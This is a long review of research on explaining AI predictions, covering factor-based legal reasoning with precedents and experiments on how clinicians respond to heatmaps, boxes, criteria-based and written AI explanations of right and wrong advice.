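1. The plaintiff cites *Deceived*, a case that the plaintiff won and that shares two factors with *Bribed*.
2. The defendant distinguishes *Deceived* by pointing out that nobody deceived the company in *Bribed*, and that its formula can be reverse-engineered. The defendant can also cite *NoMeasures* as a counterexample, since it shares two factors with *Bribed* as well and the defendant won.
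3. The plaintiff replies that bribery is as improper as deception. The information in *Deceived* was obtainable elsewhere, which is a similar weakness to being reverse-engineerable, and the plaintiff still won. *NoMeasures* is a poor comparison because that plaintiff had not protected its secret.

A difference between two cases is a distinction only if it makes the new case weaker than the precedent for the side citing the precedent. The defendant cannot distinguish *Deceived* on the ground that the information there was obtainable elsewhere, because the absence of that factor in *Bribed* makes the company's case stronger.

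### When a precedent binds

These arguments don't determine which side should win. The philosopher John Horty developed a theory of precedential constraint, which specifies when past decisions leave a court only one consistent outcome. *Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers* (Liu, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) sets out two versions of this theory.

In the result model, let W be the factors that favoured the winner of a precedent and L those that favoured the loser. Let W′ and L′ be the factors favouring the same two sides in a new case. The new case must come out the same way if:

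W ⊆ W′ and L′ ⊆ L

If a new case has every factor that helped the winner of an earlier case and no additional factor for the loser, it is at least as strong for the winning side, so a court that decided it the other way would contradict the precedent.

In the reason model, W contains only the factors that the earlier court relied on, so a precedent can bind more cases. Liu and colleagues suppose that the court in *Deceived* relied on the deception alone, and that the court in *NoMeasures* relied on the disclosure to outsiders. The two precedents then have these effects:

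| Factors in the new case | Result model | Reason model |
|---|---|---|
| Security measures and deception, against information obtainable elsewhere | Plaintiff must win | Plaintiff must win |
| Deception, against disclosure and information obtainable elsewhere | Open | Plaintiff must win |
| Bribery, against disclosure, information obtainable elsewhere and reverse-engineerable | Defendant must win | Defendant must win |
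| Bribery, against reverse-engineerable information | Open | Open |
| *Bribed* | Open | Open |

*Deceived* binds in the first row because the new case has both of the plaintiff factors from *Deceived* and one fewer defendant factor. The new case in the second row lacks the security measures, which is a valid distinction unless the earlier court considered deception sufficient. *Deceived* doesn't bind in *Bribed*, where there was no deception and the information could be reverse-engineered. *NoMeasures* doesn't bind either, because the company in *Bribed* took security measures. A judge could therefore decide *Bribed* either way without contradicting these precedents. The judge couldn't learn this from an opaque prediction that the plaintiff will probably win.

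The rule assumes that past decisions are consistent. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) gives an example in which they aren't. The plaintiff won one case but lost another that had more factors in the plaintiff's favour and fewer against. These precedents could then require opposite outcomes in a third case, and its facts alone couldn't settle it. Bench-Capon adds that real courts may not follow the formal rule at all.

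### Issues and factor hierarchies

Precedents seldom bind in the result model, because 26 factors allow about 67 million combinations and a lawyer can usually find some distinction. CATO reduces this problem by arranging its factors in a hierarchy, with legal issues at the top and more specific concerns in between. A plaintiff must show that the information was a trade secret, meaning that it was valuable and the plaintiff kept it adequately secret. The plaintiff must also show that the defendant misappropriated it, for example by improper means or by breaching a confidence.

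Bench-Capon criticises a later system that explains verdicts with the three-step exchange but without this hierarchy. The system lists every reply that its formal definitions allow, so the reader has to work out which ones make legal sense. For example, it offers bribery as an answer to the point that the formula could be reverse-engineered, although bribery concerns how the rival got the information and reverse-engineering concerns whether the information was worth protecting.

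In *Bribed*, sorting the factors by issue removes most of the argument:

- **Improper means.** The rival has no factor to set against the bribery, so it doesn't matter that *Deceived* involved deception instead.
- **Secrecy.** The company's security measures compete with its disclosure to outsiders. *Deceived* favours the company on this issue, and *NoMeasures* is not a counterexample because it involved no security measures.
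- **Value.** The rival argues that information anyone can reverse-engineer has little value. Bench-Capon answers with *Mason v. Jack Daniel Distillery*, a real case about the recipe for a drink called Lynchburg Lemonade. Mason won despite evidence that others could easily duplicate it.

*Mason* also involved a unique product, so the rival could distinguish the case under the result model. But the court's discussion of duplication doesn't mention uniqueness, and Bench-Capon infers that security measures alone outweigh reverse-engineerability, in which case the company wins.

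A lawyer can read *Mason* and challenge this inference. The court wrote that evidence of easy duplication "should be weighed and considered along with" the evidence of a trade secret, which could mean that judges should weigh it again in each case. The result also depends on how the hierarchy is arranged. Bench-Capon lists security measures under value as well as secrecy, partly to fit *Mason*. An earlier version listed them only under secrecy, which would leave the company with no answer on value.

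Treating issues separately also lets precedents settle more cases. Each issue in Bench-Capon's scheme has at most five elements, and therefore at most 32 combinations, and fewer than 150 suitable precedents could resolve them all. Bench-Capon accepts that this is optimistic, since the law changes and some past decisions are biased or wrong.

### Legal factors and feature attributions

A Shapley calculation might give "reverse-engineerable" a positive share of a statistical model's prediction that a plaintiff will win. This may accurately describe the model, perhaps because plaintiffs with reverse-engineerable products happened to have strong cases in its training data. But it reverses the factor's legal meaning, much as the pneumonia models treated asthma as a sign of safety. In CATO, reverse-engineerability always favours the defendant, and its importance relative to other factors comes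 from decided cases instead of a model's weights.

Those decisions have an authority that attributions lack. *Towards Explainability in Legal Outcome Prediction Models* (2024) argues that explanations should use precedent because it binds later courts, and because lawyers and judges already know how to reason with it. If an attribution gives reverse-engineerability a share of 0.2, a lawyer can question whether the model is any good, but can't cite a case showing that the share should be 0.1.

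Opponents can also challenge a legal factor directly. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (2025) emphasises that people can challenge and reassess arguments. In an example from the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2021) that uses two real cases, a defendant cites *Yokana* to argue that a plaintiff should lose because the information can be reverse-engineered. The plaintiff can respond with *American Precision*, where the information could also be reverse-engineered, but the defendant knew it was confidential and the plaintiff won.

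However, a legally sound argument can be an unfaithful explanation of a prediction. Bench-Capon describes two ways to combine factors with machine learning. In one, a model identifies the factors in a case and the system explains the outcome in terms of them. In the other, a separate case-based program runs alongside the predictor and constructs an argument for the predictor's verdict, but that argument may have nothing to do with how the predictor reached it.

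A program that explains a prediction in this way also takes the verdict as given and treats the winning side's replies as successful. For an open case like *Bribed*, it could write a respectable argument for either side. A judge who saw only the argument for the predicted winner might not realise that the precedents allow both outcomes. Showing both arguments would let the judge compare them.

Precedential constraint can also help auditors test an opaque predictor. In the formal model that Liu and colleagues propose, strengthening the winning side's case must never change the outcome. An auditor could take a case in which the predictor favors the plaintiff, add security measures, which strengthen the plaintiff's case, and run it again. If the prediction switches to the defendant, it violates the constraint.

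### Language models and legal factors

Someone has to list the factors before a program can use them, which can mean reading hundreds of cases. *Using LLMs to Discover Legal Factors* (Gray, Savelka and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models could do some of this work. The cases concerned whether police who had stopped a car had reasonable suspicion of drug trafficking. The models proposed factors from parts of 50 opinions, and either a person new to this area of law or a language model then refined the list.

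The researchers judged each list by how well its factors predicted courts' decisions, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. An existing list, written by experts and applied to the cases by an expert, scored 0.56 with one prediction method and 0.66 with another. The list the person had refined scored between 0.30 and 0.56, depending on the prediction method and on which language model applied the list. Lists produced entirely by language models scored at most 0.36. The test used at most about 35 cases, so small differences between scores mean little.

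All the new lists, including the one the person refined, contained legally irrelevant factors. One was the officer's training and experience, which courts often mention but which affects the credibility of the officer's testimony, not whether the driver was acting suspiciously. One model also found a plausible factor missing from the experts' list, the use of disguise, in a case where a driver was carrying boxes in Christmas wrapping paper.

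Comparing cases is a separate skill. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues, 2026) tested models from 2025 on pairs of artificial trade-secret cases already expressed as CATO factors. Each of the three tasks had 253 pairs, and a rule-based program supplied the correct answers.

| Task | Accuracy of five reasoning models | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| List every distinction between two cases | 100% | 100% |
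| Decide whether one side can emphasise a given distinction and the other can downplay it | 65% to 92% | 92% |
| List every significant distinction | 11% to 34% | 23% |

A distinction is significant if a lawyer can emphasise it and the opponent can't downplay it. The lack of deception in *Bribed* is not significant, for example, because bribery supports the same legal point. An answer to the last task counted as correct only if the whole list was right, which makes low scores more likely. But this scoring rule doesn't fully explain GPT-5's result. Even with eight distinctions per pair, the maximum possible, a model that judged each one correctly 92% of the time, with independent errors, would get the whole list right about half the time.

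Zhang and colleagues also report that models wrote more reasoning when they were wrong, although the paper's figures show the opposite for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models may do much better on all these tasks. Either way, a developer could use a language model only to identify factors and leave the comparison to a rule-based program like the one that supplied the answers.

Factor-based explanations would require models to recognise factors reliably in ordinary text. In *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, Zhang and Ashley (2026) looked for all 26 CATO factors in the internal activity of three small open models as they read short, computer-generated passages. For each factor, they trained a simple classifier to tell from this activity whether a passage contained it. Given one passage with the factor and one without, the best classifiers scored the passage with the factor higher at least 99.8%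 of the time.

The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activity into thousands of candidate features. A single feature was enough to rank the passages correctly 86% to 100% of the time, depending on the factor and model. In the smallest model, the same feature worked best for both information that *could* be reverse-engineered and information that the defendant *had* reverse-engineered. CATO treats these as different factors, so developers could use overlaps like this to find where a model might confuse the two.

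These results don't show that the models understand the factors. A classifier that used only the words and word pairs in each passage was also nearly perfect, so the models may have identified the factors from wording alone. Zhang and Ashley didn't test whether changing the features would change what the models write. Real court opinions are also longer than these passages and contain disputed facts and several factors.

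### Classifying facts and testing explanations

Each area of law needs its own factor list. CATO's trade secret factors, for example, do not apply to bail hearings. Courts also sometimes add new factors to established lists.

Someone also has to decide which factors the facts of a case support. Suppose the company in *Bribed* protected its formula with a password that half the staff knew. If a judge thinks this is too weak to count as a security measure, bribery is the company's only remaining factor. In the reason model, *NoMeasures* then binds and the rival must win. A lawyer who checks the cited precedents but not this classification would miss the most important step in the argument.

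Some facts also have to be judged together. Bench-Capon discusses an example about whether someone who works abroad has changed their home for tax purposes. One person who was away for 36 months and earned 60% of their income abroad was found to have changed it. Another who was away for 48 months but earned only 20% abroad was found not to have. Bench-Capon suggests a combined factor for whether the foreign income is sufficient given the length of the absence, but people can still disagree about how much is sufficient.

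No published experiment appears to have tested whether CATO-style explanations improve judges' or lawyers' reliance on AI advice. More broadly, Williams (2026) writes in *From Process to Evidence* that there is no adequate body of evidence on how often legal AI tools fail, how serious the failures are, or how easily people detect them.

The closest experiments provide only indirect evidence about explanations of AI advice in law. In *Investigating the Influence of Legal Case Retrieval Systems on Users' Decision Process* (2023), participants, mostly law students, gave harsher sentences after seeing precedents with harsher sentences, but lighter precedents had no significant effect. This suggests that the choice of precedents can influence decisions, but the study didn't test explanations of AI advice. In *Artificial intelligence and renegotiation of commercial lease contracts affected by pandemic-related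 contingencies* (2022), 138 people with legal backgrounds saw SHAP explanations. The judges among them became markedly more confident in the model's prediction, but this doesn't show whether they would have rejected a wrong one. In *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022), eight judges who saw counterfactual explanations of a pretrial risk score didn't change their decisions.

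A direct test would give lawyers right and wrong predictions, with and without the three-step exchange, and measure correction and resistance rates. It should include arguments that omit a binding counterexample because, as Williams points out, a lawyer can find a missing case only by redoing the research.

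## Clinicians shown heatmaps and feature explanations

Experiments on AI advice are more common in medicine than in law, and one lowered expectations of heatmaps. The US Food and Drug Administration had asked developers to make their models' logic as transparent as possible, and regulators hoped that clinicians would then notice when a model was wrong. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether they did, using 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states.

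### Sound and biased models

The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be a cause. They assessed two patients without AI and six with a model's ratings for the three diseases. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heatmaps as well as ratings, while the other 231 saw only ratings.

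A reasonably accurate model produced the ratings for three of the six patients, and models that the researchers had deliberately biased produced the rest. One biased model rated pneumonia as likely if the patient was 80 or older. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, that model's heatmaps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs.

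| Source of advice | Accuracy with ratings only | Accuracy with heatmaps added |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | not applicable |
| Sound model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The sound model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 5.2) and by 4.4 points with them (2.0 to 6.9). The intervals overlap widely, so the extra 1.5 points could easily be due to chance.

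The biased models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without heatmaps and 9.1 points with them. This difference was not statistically significant either, with a confidence interval from 2.7 points worse with heatmaps to 7.2 points better. Some protection is therefore still possible, but even a 7.2-point benefit would have offset less than two-thirds of the 11.3-point loss.

A hospital could use these figures to estimate how much bias it can tolerate. The losses from biased ratings cancel out the gains from sound ones when about one rating in five is biased without heatmaps, or about one in three with them. Both estimates are rough, and a hospital seldom knows how many of its model's ratings are biased.

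### Why clinicians missed the bias

Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had meant the biased models' heatmaps to be obviously wrong. The heatmaps highlighted only parts of the X-ray unrelated to the disease, and the researchers had expected clinicians to notice this and disregard the models' ratings. But many clinicians either didn't recognise the error or didn't act on it.

One reason may be that they weren't looking for bias. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that 66.7% of participants didn't know that AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics. Someone who doesn't expect a model to use age has little reason to connect a coloured collarbone with age, and may think the heatmap is imprecise. Jabbour similarly said in the university's account that "the clinician has to understand what the explanation is communicating".

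Accuracy fell mainly because the biased models led clinicians to diagnose diseases that patients didn't have, which lowered specificity. Adding heatmaps did little to prevent this.

The participants answered a web survey, with no real patients at risk. They were also younger than average for their professions, and specialists in reading images might have understood the heatmaps better. But the problem could be worse in a hospital. An editorial published with the study warned that time pressure would probably make clinicians more likely to defer to the software.

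### Arrows and correct advice

Visual explanations look more helpful in experiments where all the advice is correct. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, showed eight chest X-rays to 223 physicians in the United States and Canada. Each X-ray came with written findings and a diagnosis, and half also had arrows pointing to the area that supported the diagnosis. The researchers told some physicians that the advice came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

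The sample included 106 radiologists and 117 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often read X-rays but have less training in it. Arrows improved the non-radiologists' accuracy by 5.7%, which was statistically significant. The radiologists' improvement of 3.4% was not significant, perhaps because they were already right on most cases. On the hardest X-ray, arrows seemed to help the radiologists considerably. Non-radiologists were right 87% of the time when the advice was labeled as coming from AI and included arrows, close to the 88% that radiologists achieved when the advice was attributed to a colleague and had no arrows.

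All the advice was correct, and Gaube and colleagues counted a diagnosis as accurate whenever the physician agreed with it. A physician who accepted every diagnosis without opening an X-ray would have scored 100%. The results show that arrows make some physicians more willing to accept correct advice, but they don't show that arrows help physicians judge whether advice is correct.

Gaube and colleagues gave physicians only correct advice because they wanted to test an ideal system. They also worried that a few errors among only eight cases would lead physicians to dismiss the adviser altogether. In the team's earlier experiment with the same X-rays, physicians often failed to reject wrong advice, and the researchers expect these participants would have failed too. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) also tested only correct advice.

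### Boxes, example images and wrong advice

Prinster and colleagues used the same set of X-rays in a 2024 experiment that included wrong advice. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) cites it as evidence that the format of an explanation matters. The participants were 220 US physicians, of whom 132 were radiologists and most were still in training. They looked at each X-ray, saw a simulated AI's diagnosis, and accepted, edited or rejected it. The AI was right on six of the eight cases.

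Some physicians saw boxes around the areas of the X-ray that supported the diagnosis. The researchers call this a local explanation because it concerns the particular image. Others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease next to the patient's. This is called a global explanation because it illustrates how the AI works in general, by comparing images with standard examples. Radiologists prepared both kinds by hand to imitate a high-performing system.

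| Outcome | Boxes on the image | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Accuracy when the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Average time on right advice | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Average time on wrong advice | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

Boxes helped physicians follow correct advice and saved almost four seconds per case. When the advice was wrong, physicians in both groups usually got the diagnosis wrong. The small difference between the groups could be due to chance, because the experiment had relatively few wrong diagnoses. In one case, the X-ray was normal but the AI diagnosed pneumonia in part of the left lung. Six of the 28 physicians who saw this advice with a box reached the right conclusion, compared with 11 of the 28 who saw it with an example.

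Across all cases, physicians shown boxes were right 75.7% of the time, and would have been right 75.3% of the time if they had always followed the AI. Physicians shown examples were right 70.7% of the time, but would have been right 75.2% of the time if they had always followed it. Boxes therefore helped mostly by keeping physicians from overriding good advice.

The time physicians spent also suggests that wrong advice did not make them suspicious. They spent less than a second longer on wrong advice than on right advice, a difference that was not statistically significant, and suspicion would probably have slowed them down more. The researchers also measured how quickly physicians came to agree with the AI, a measure they describe as reliance without verification. Physicians shown boxes agreed faster, whether the advice was right or wrong.

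Physicians seemed unaware of these effects, since the type of explanation did not significantly change their confidence or how useful they found the advice. When the advice was correct, boxes helped non-radiologists respond to it only if the AI reported high confidence, and helped radiologists only if it reported low confidence. A hospital that tested boxes on only one group could therefore draw the wrong conclusion about the other.

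The experiment had no group that saw a diagnosis without an explanation, so it can't show whether either format was better than no explanation. Physicians also didn't record their own diagnosis before seeing the advice, so they may have made some of their errors on wrong advice anyway.

### Explanations built from dermatologists' criteria

Rudin pointed out that heatmaps show where a model found something but not what it found, and boxes have the same limitation. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, call this the interpretability gap. A dermatologist who finds a suspicious feature in the highlighted part of a mole may assume that the AI used it, when the AI may have responded to a ruler or a surgical pen mark in the same area.

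The team therefore trained a model on explanations that dermatologists had written. The model names established visual characteristics that distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from ordinary moles, and marks where they appear. In the 2024 study, these explanations significantly increased dermatologists' confidence and trust in the system. Their accuracy was higher than with the AI's diagnosis alone, but not significantly.

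A second study used an improved model and showed only the model's highest-confidence explanation. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, tracked the eye movements of 76 dermatologists as each diagnosed 16 images, half of them melanomas. The dermatologists first saw the images with only the AI's diagnoses, and later with explanations added. Their average accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, a statistically significant gain. Accuracy improved for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22. More experienced dermatologists didn't benefit more or less than others.

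Since the explanations always came second, some of this gain may have come from seeing the images again. Chanda and colleagues consider this unlikely because doctors remember medical images poorly, although their evidence about memory comes from radiology. A dermatologist could also judge an image better on a second look without remembering the first.

The dermatologists looked longer when they disagreed with the AI. Without explanations, their eyes settled on an average of 14.2 points when they agreed and 19.6 when they disagreed. With explanations, the averages were 16.7 and 22.7. Each pause lasted about 0.3 seconds, so disagreement added roughly two seconds both with and without explanations, while explanations added less than one second when the dermatologist agreed. When the AI was wrong, the researchers found no significant difference between the two phases. The extra scrutiny seems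 to have come from disagreement rather than the explanations.

The gain in accuracy doesn't establish that dermatologists rejected more bad advice. In the part of the study that used a dedicated eye tracker, 25 dermatologists made 400 diagnoses in each phase. Explanations raised the number of diagnoses that matched the AI's from 342 to 355 and increased accuracy from 84.0% to 86.3%, or about nine more correct diagnoses. Because there were only two possible answers, these figures imply that the dermatologists agreed with about 11 more of the AI's correct diagnoses and two more of its wrong ones. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, but they show no improvement in rejecting wrong advice.

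### Transparent help for sleep scorers

Kraft and colleagues studied a task that takes hours instead of seconds. Eight professional sleep scorers searched overnight recordings for arousals, brief disruptions of sleep that help doctors diagnose conditions such as sleep apnoea. They worked without help, with black-box help that only marked likely arousals, or with transparent help that also showed the model's confidence over time, its threshold for reporting an arousal, and the signals that contributed most to each suggestion. Scorers received help either from the start or as a check after scoring alone.

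When scorers used the AI to check their work afterward, the transparent version improved their identification of individual arousals by a median of about 30% over the black-box version. But scoring took longer with the transparent version, and checking afterward took longer than having the AI's help from the start. Most scorers preferred help from the start, and seven of the eight said they would adopt the system with minor changes or none.

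The 30% figure needs caution, partly because there were only eight scorers. Each condition also used a different patient's recording, and scorers did the transparent condition after the corresponding black-box one, when they had had more practice. The AI found 95% of the labelled arousals on the recording for the transparent check and 85% on the one for the black-box check. The researchers adjusted for the AI's overall performance on each recording, but this can't remove every difference between patients.

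They also judged accuracy against the clinical labels on which they had trained the AI. A scorer who accepted more suggestions could therefore appear more accurate without checking them better. Kraft and colleagues acknowledge that close agreement with the AI may reflect compliance. About 40% of the AI's suggestions on the transparent-check recording matched no labelled arousal, so scorers had plenty of errors to catch. However, the main score combines false alarms with missed arousals, so it doesn't show how many wrong suggestions the explanations helped scorers reject.

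One of the explanations, a chart of the model's most important signals, put abdominal breathing, pulse and chest breathing at the top, although scoring guidelines require every arousal to be visible in the recording of brain activity. A scorer couldn't tell from the chart whether the model was relying on indirect signs of arousal, much as the biased X-ray model relied on signs of age, or whether the ranking was an artefact of the attribution method. The method compared each recording with random noise, which suits some signals better than others.

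### Finding errors and earning trust

Other research gives little reason to think these experiments were unusually unfavourable to explanations. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026) reviewed 13 studies of how explanations affected clinicians' performance with AI. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found harm. In two studies, clinicians trusted the AI less when wrong advice came with an explanation. Lower trust is the right response to wrong advice, but it helps patients only if clinicians also reject the advice.

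Even when judged only on accuracy, heatmaps often add little to the AI's prediction. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time without AI, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap, but the last increase was not significant. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

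Larger gains sometimes come from experiments that can't isolate the explanation's effect. In *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool* (2026), 20 physicians predicted whether treatment would control patients' lung cancer. After they saw a model's predictions with SHAP explanations, their accuracy rose from 57% to 65%, and they identified 87% of the patients whose disease was controlled, up from 72%. Specificity fell slightly. The physicians saw the predictions and explanations together, so the gain may have come entirely from the predictions.

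The evidence that explanations in clinical terms win clinicians' trust is stronger than the evidence that they expose errors. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (2026) interviewed radiologists who had used three kinds of explanation to judge how far a cancer had spread. They most trusted the kind that followed clinical reasoning. A simpler kind let them check individual lesions and find mistakes. A more abstract kind was hard to interpret and lowered their confidence, but this loss of confidence was sometimes justified, because the explanations revealed errors in the system's overall decisions.

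None of these experiments compares clinical criteria with heatmaps on the same wrong diagnoses. The dermatologists' gain of 2.8 points is larger than the 1.5 points that heatmaps added to a sound model in the respiratory study, but the tasks, participants and designs were too different to rank the formats. A named clinical feature gives a doctor a more specific claim to check than a coloured area does, but the evidence that doctors use such claims to reject wrong advice is so far no stronger than the evidence that they use heatmaps to do so.

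## Clinicians shown written reasons

The results of three large experiments published since December 2025 seem to conflict on whether written reasons help clinicians use an AI's advice. The reasons made medical students more accurate when the AI was right but less accurate when it was wrong. They appeared to help radiologists catch errors, and in dermatology they misled lay people but apparently not physicians.

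### Sound reasons for wrong verdicts

An earlier experiment, *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024), tested whether it matters if the reasons are true. The participants were 85 doctors and medical students who had trained in reading X-rays but weren't specialist radiologists. They each saw 80 chest X-rays with an AI's verdict on a single finding: 20 with only the verdict, 20 with a heatmap, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both. The same underlying model produced all the verdicts, and the researchers chose cases so that 70% of the verdicts were right.

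Written explanations alone made participants over-rely on the AI. Adding a heatmap reduced this, and the combination was the most useful format. This may be because readers can compare the two and notice errors, such as when the text describes the left lung but the heatmap highlights the right.

Three radiologists also rated how much of each explanation was factually correct. Accurate explanations helped participants accept right verdicts, and inaccurate ones helped them notice wrong verdicts. But accurate explanations for wrong verdicts misled them. In one case, the AI wrongly reported bleeding into the air sacs of the lung, and explanations that the radiologists had rated as highly accurate led participants to agree. Checking each statement in those explanations would have revealed few errors.

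### Medical students choosing drugs

Khanna and colleagues had 257 medical students choose drugs, though they describe the experiment as a study of diagnosis. Each student answered 15 questions like the one about atorvastatin and fenofibrate. For each question, the student divided 100 percentage points among five drugs, saw advice from GPT-4o with or without its reasons, and then divided the points again. "Accuracy" in the paper is the percentage a student put on the right drug, so it reflects the student's certainty as well as the choice.

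When the AI was right, explanations raised accuracy from 87.4% to 93.7%, a gain of 6.3 points. When it was wrong, they lowered accuracy from 14.3% to 9.4%, a loss of 4.9 points. Since the AI was right on 73% of the questions, the average gain was 3.3 points. The effects were largest when only the student or only the AI was right at first:

| Student's first choice | AI's advice | Final accuracy, advice only | Final accuracy, advice with reasons |
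|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 96.2% | 96.8% |
| Wrong | Right | 74.6% | 88.4% |
| Right | Wrong | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 4.9% | 3.6% |

Explanations raised scores by about 14 points when only the AI was right and lowered them by about 14 points when only the student was right. The average rose because the AI was more accurate than the students, who had scored 62% on a preliminary test. The best-performing group averaged 72.1%, slightly less than the 73.4% it would have scored by putting every point on the AI's answer.

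The students who saw no explanations also trusted the AI too much, revising their beliefs as if it were 84% accurate when it was right and 76% accurate when it was wrong. Explanations raised these figures by about four and three percentage points, respectively.

Explanations also made students' confidence a poorer guide to their accuracy. Khanna and colleagues measured confidence on a scale from 0.2, when a student spread points evenly across the five drugs, to 1, when a student put every point on one drug. Explanations raised confidence from 0.890 to 0.922 after correct advice and from 0.840 to 0.886 after incorrect advice, so confidence differed less between correct and incorrect advice.

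### Probabilities alongside reasons

Half the students saw a single recommendation, and the others saw the AI's top two drugs with a probability for each. Explanations of wrong advice lowered performance by 6.6 points among students who saw probabilities and by 3.1 points among those who did not. Khanna and colleagues had predicted that probabilities would make students more cautious about wrong advice. They suggest that a convincing explanation resolves the doubt that the probabilities express.

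This doesn't mean that hospitals should hide probabilities. After wrong advice, students who saw probabilities and reasons averaged 11.6%, while those who saw a single recommendation averaged 7.3% with reasons and 10.4% without. The probabilities seem to have protected students, and the explanations removed much of that protection. Part of the protection may have come from the second drug on the AI's list, which was sometimes the right one. The 3.5-point difference between the two losses is also uncertain, because the paper's standard errors imply a margin of error of about six points either way.

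### Who should see explanations

Khanna and colleagues also compared students by ability and confidence. Students whose first answers were accurate but unsure, called "humble experts" in the paper, lost 12.4 points when the AI was wrong and gained 3.6 when it was right. Those whose first answers were inaccurate but confident, called "overconfident novices", lost 3.7 and gained 14.9. Everyone in the experiment was a student, though, and the "experts" were only above the median. Accurate students also had more to lose because they had initially put more points on the right drug. A formal test didn't establish that ability changed the effect of explanations when the advice was wrong.

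From these results, the researchers simulated policies that would withhold some explanations:

| Policy | Average gain reported |
|---|---|
| Explain every recommendation | 3.3 points |
| Explain only when the AI is highly confident | 4.4 points |
| Explain only to less accurate students | 4.7 points |
| Explain only when the AI is right (impossible in practice) | 6.3 points |

The case for selective explanation depends on an averaging mistake. The 4.7-point gain applies only to the less accurate half of the students, who would receive explanations. The other half would receive none, so the average gain over all students would be about 2.3 points, less than the gain from explaining everything. The confidence policy seems to have the same problem, because it would explain only 52% of recommendations. It also selects poorly, since the AI was only slightly more accurate in high-confidence cases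 (74.4%) than in all cases (73.4%).

The paper's own figures suggest that few students would have done better without explanations. The most accurate quarter of students gained 4.2 points when the advice was right and lost 10.0 when it was wrong, which is a small net gain when the AI is right 73% of the time. The paper also values the gains from giving everyone explanations at $1.82 billion a year, but its stated inputs, 500 million diagnoses and $11,000 per error, would give about $182 billion. Neither figure is a sound basis for policy, because the experiment measured exam scores, not treatment errors.

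### Less advanced students

Khanna and colleagues' students were in their fourth to sixth years. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested 111 novices in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*. Misleading explanations significantly reduced the novices' accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it. The novices' confidence was not a reliable sign of whether their answers were right.

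According to a later commentary, *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, students in the trial answered 25 multiple-choice questions with no AI, with reliable AI help, or with AI help that sounded authoritative but was flawed. With only about 37 students per group, the trial could have missed a modest benefit. Because the comparison group had no AI, the harm may have come as much from the wrong answers as from the reasons given for them.

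*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar weakness in students who hadn't started clinical training. AI helped them most where their own diagnoses were least accurate, but they didn't reliably distinguish its helpful influence from its harmful influence.

### Radiologists and step-by-step reasons

The most favourable result comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 101 US radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience each read 20 short case descriptions with CT or MRI scans and typed a diagnosis. One group worked without AI. The others saw either GPT-4's standard answer, or a list of five possible diagnoses with a brief comment on each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasons.

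Radiologists with step-by-step reasons were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those with the standard answer (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the steps helped radiologists assess the AI's advice and override its mistakes. Their figures on how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the AI don't support the claim about mistakes:

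| | Standard answer | List of five | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's accuracy (its first diagnosis, for the list) | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Average length in words | 63 | 209 | 189 |
| Followed right diagnosis, correct explanation | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Followed right diagnosis, incorrect explanation | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Followed wrong diagnosis, correct explanation | 25.0% | 63.3% | no cases |
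| Followed wrong diagnosis, incorrect explanation | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Radiologists followed wrong advice 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasons, and 25.0% or 30.6% of the time with the standard answer. Errors in the steps don't seem to have made radiologists less likely to follow the advice. Every wrong diagnosis in the step-by-step group came with an incorrect explanation, which should have made the errors easy to catch. When the diagnosis was right, radiologists in that group followed it 94.0% of the time if the explanation was incorrect and 90.8% of the time if it was correct.

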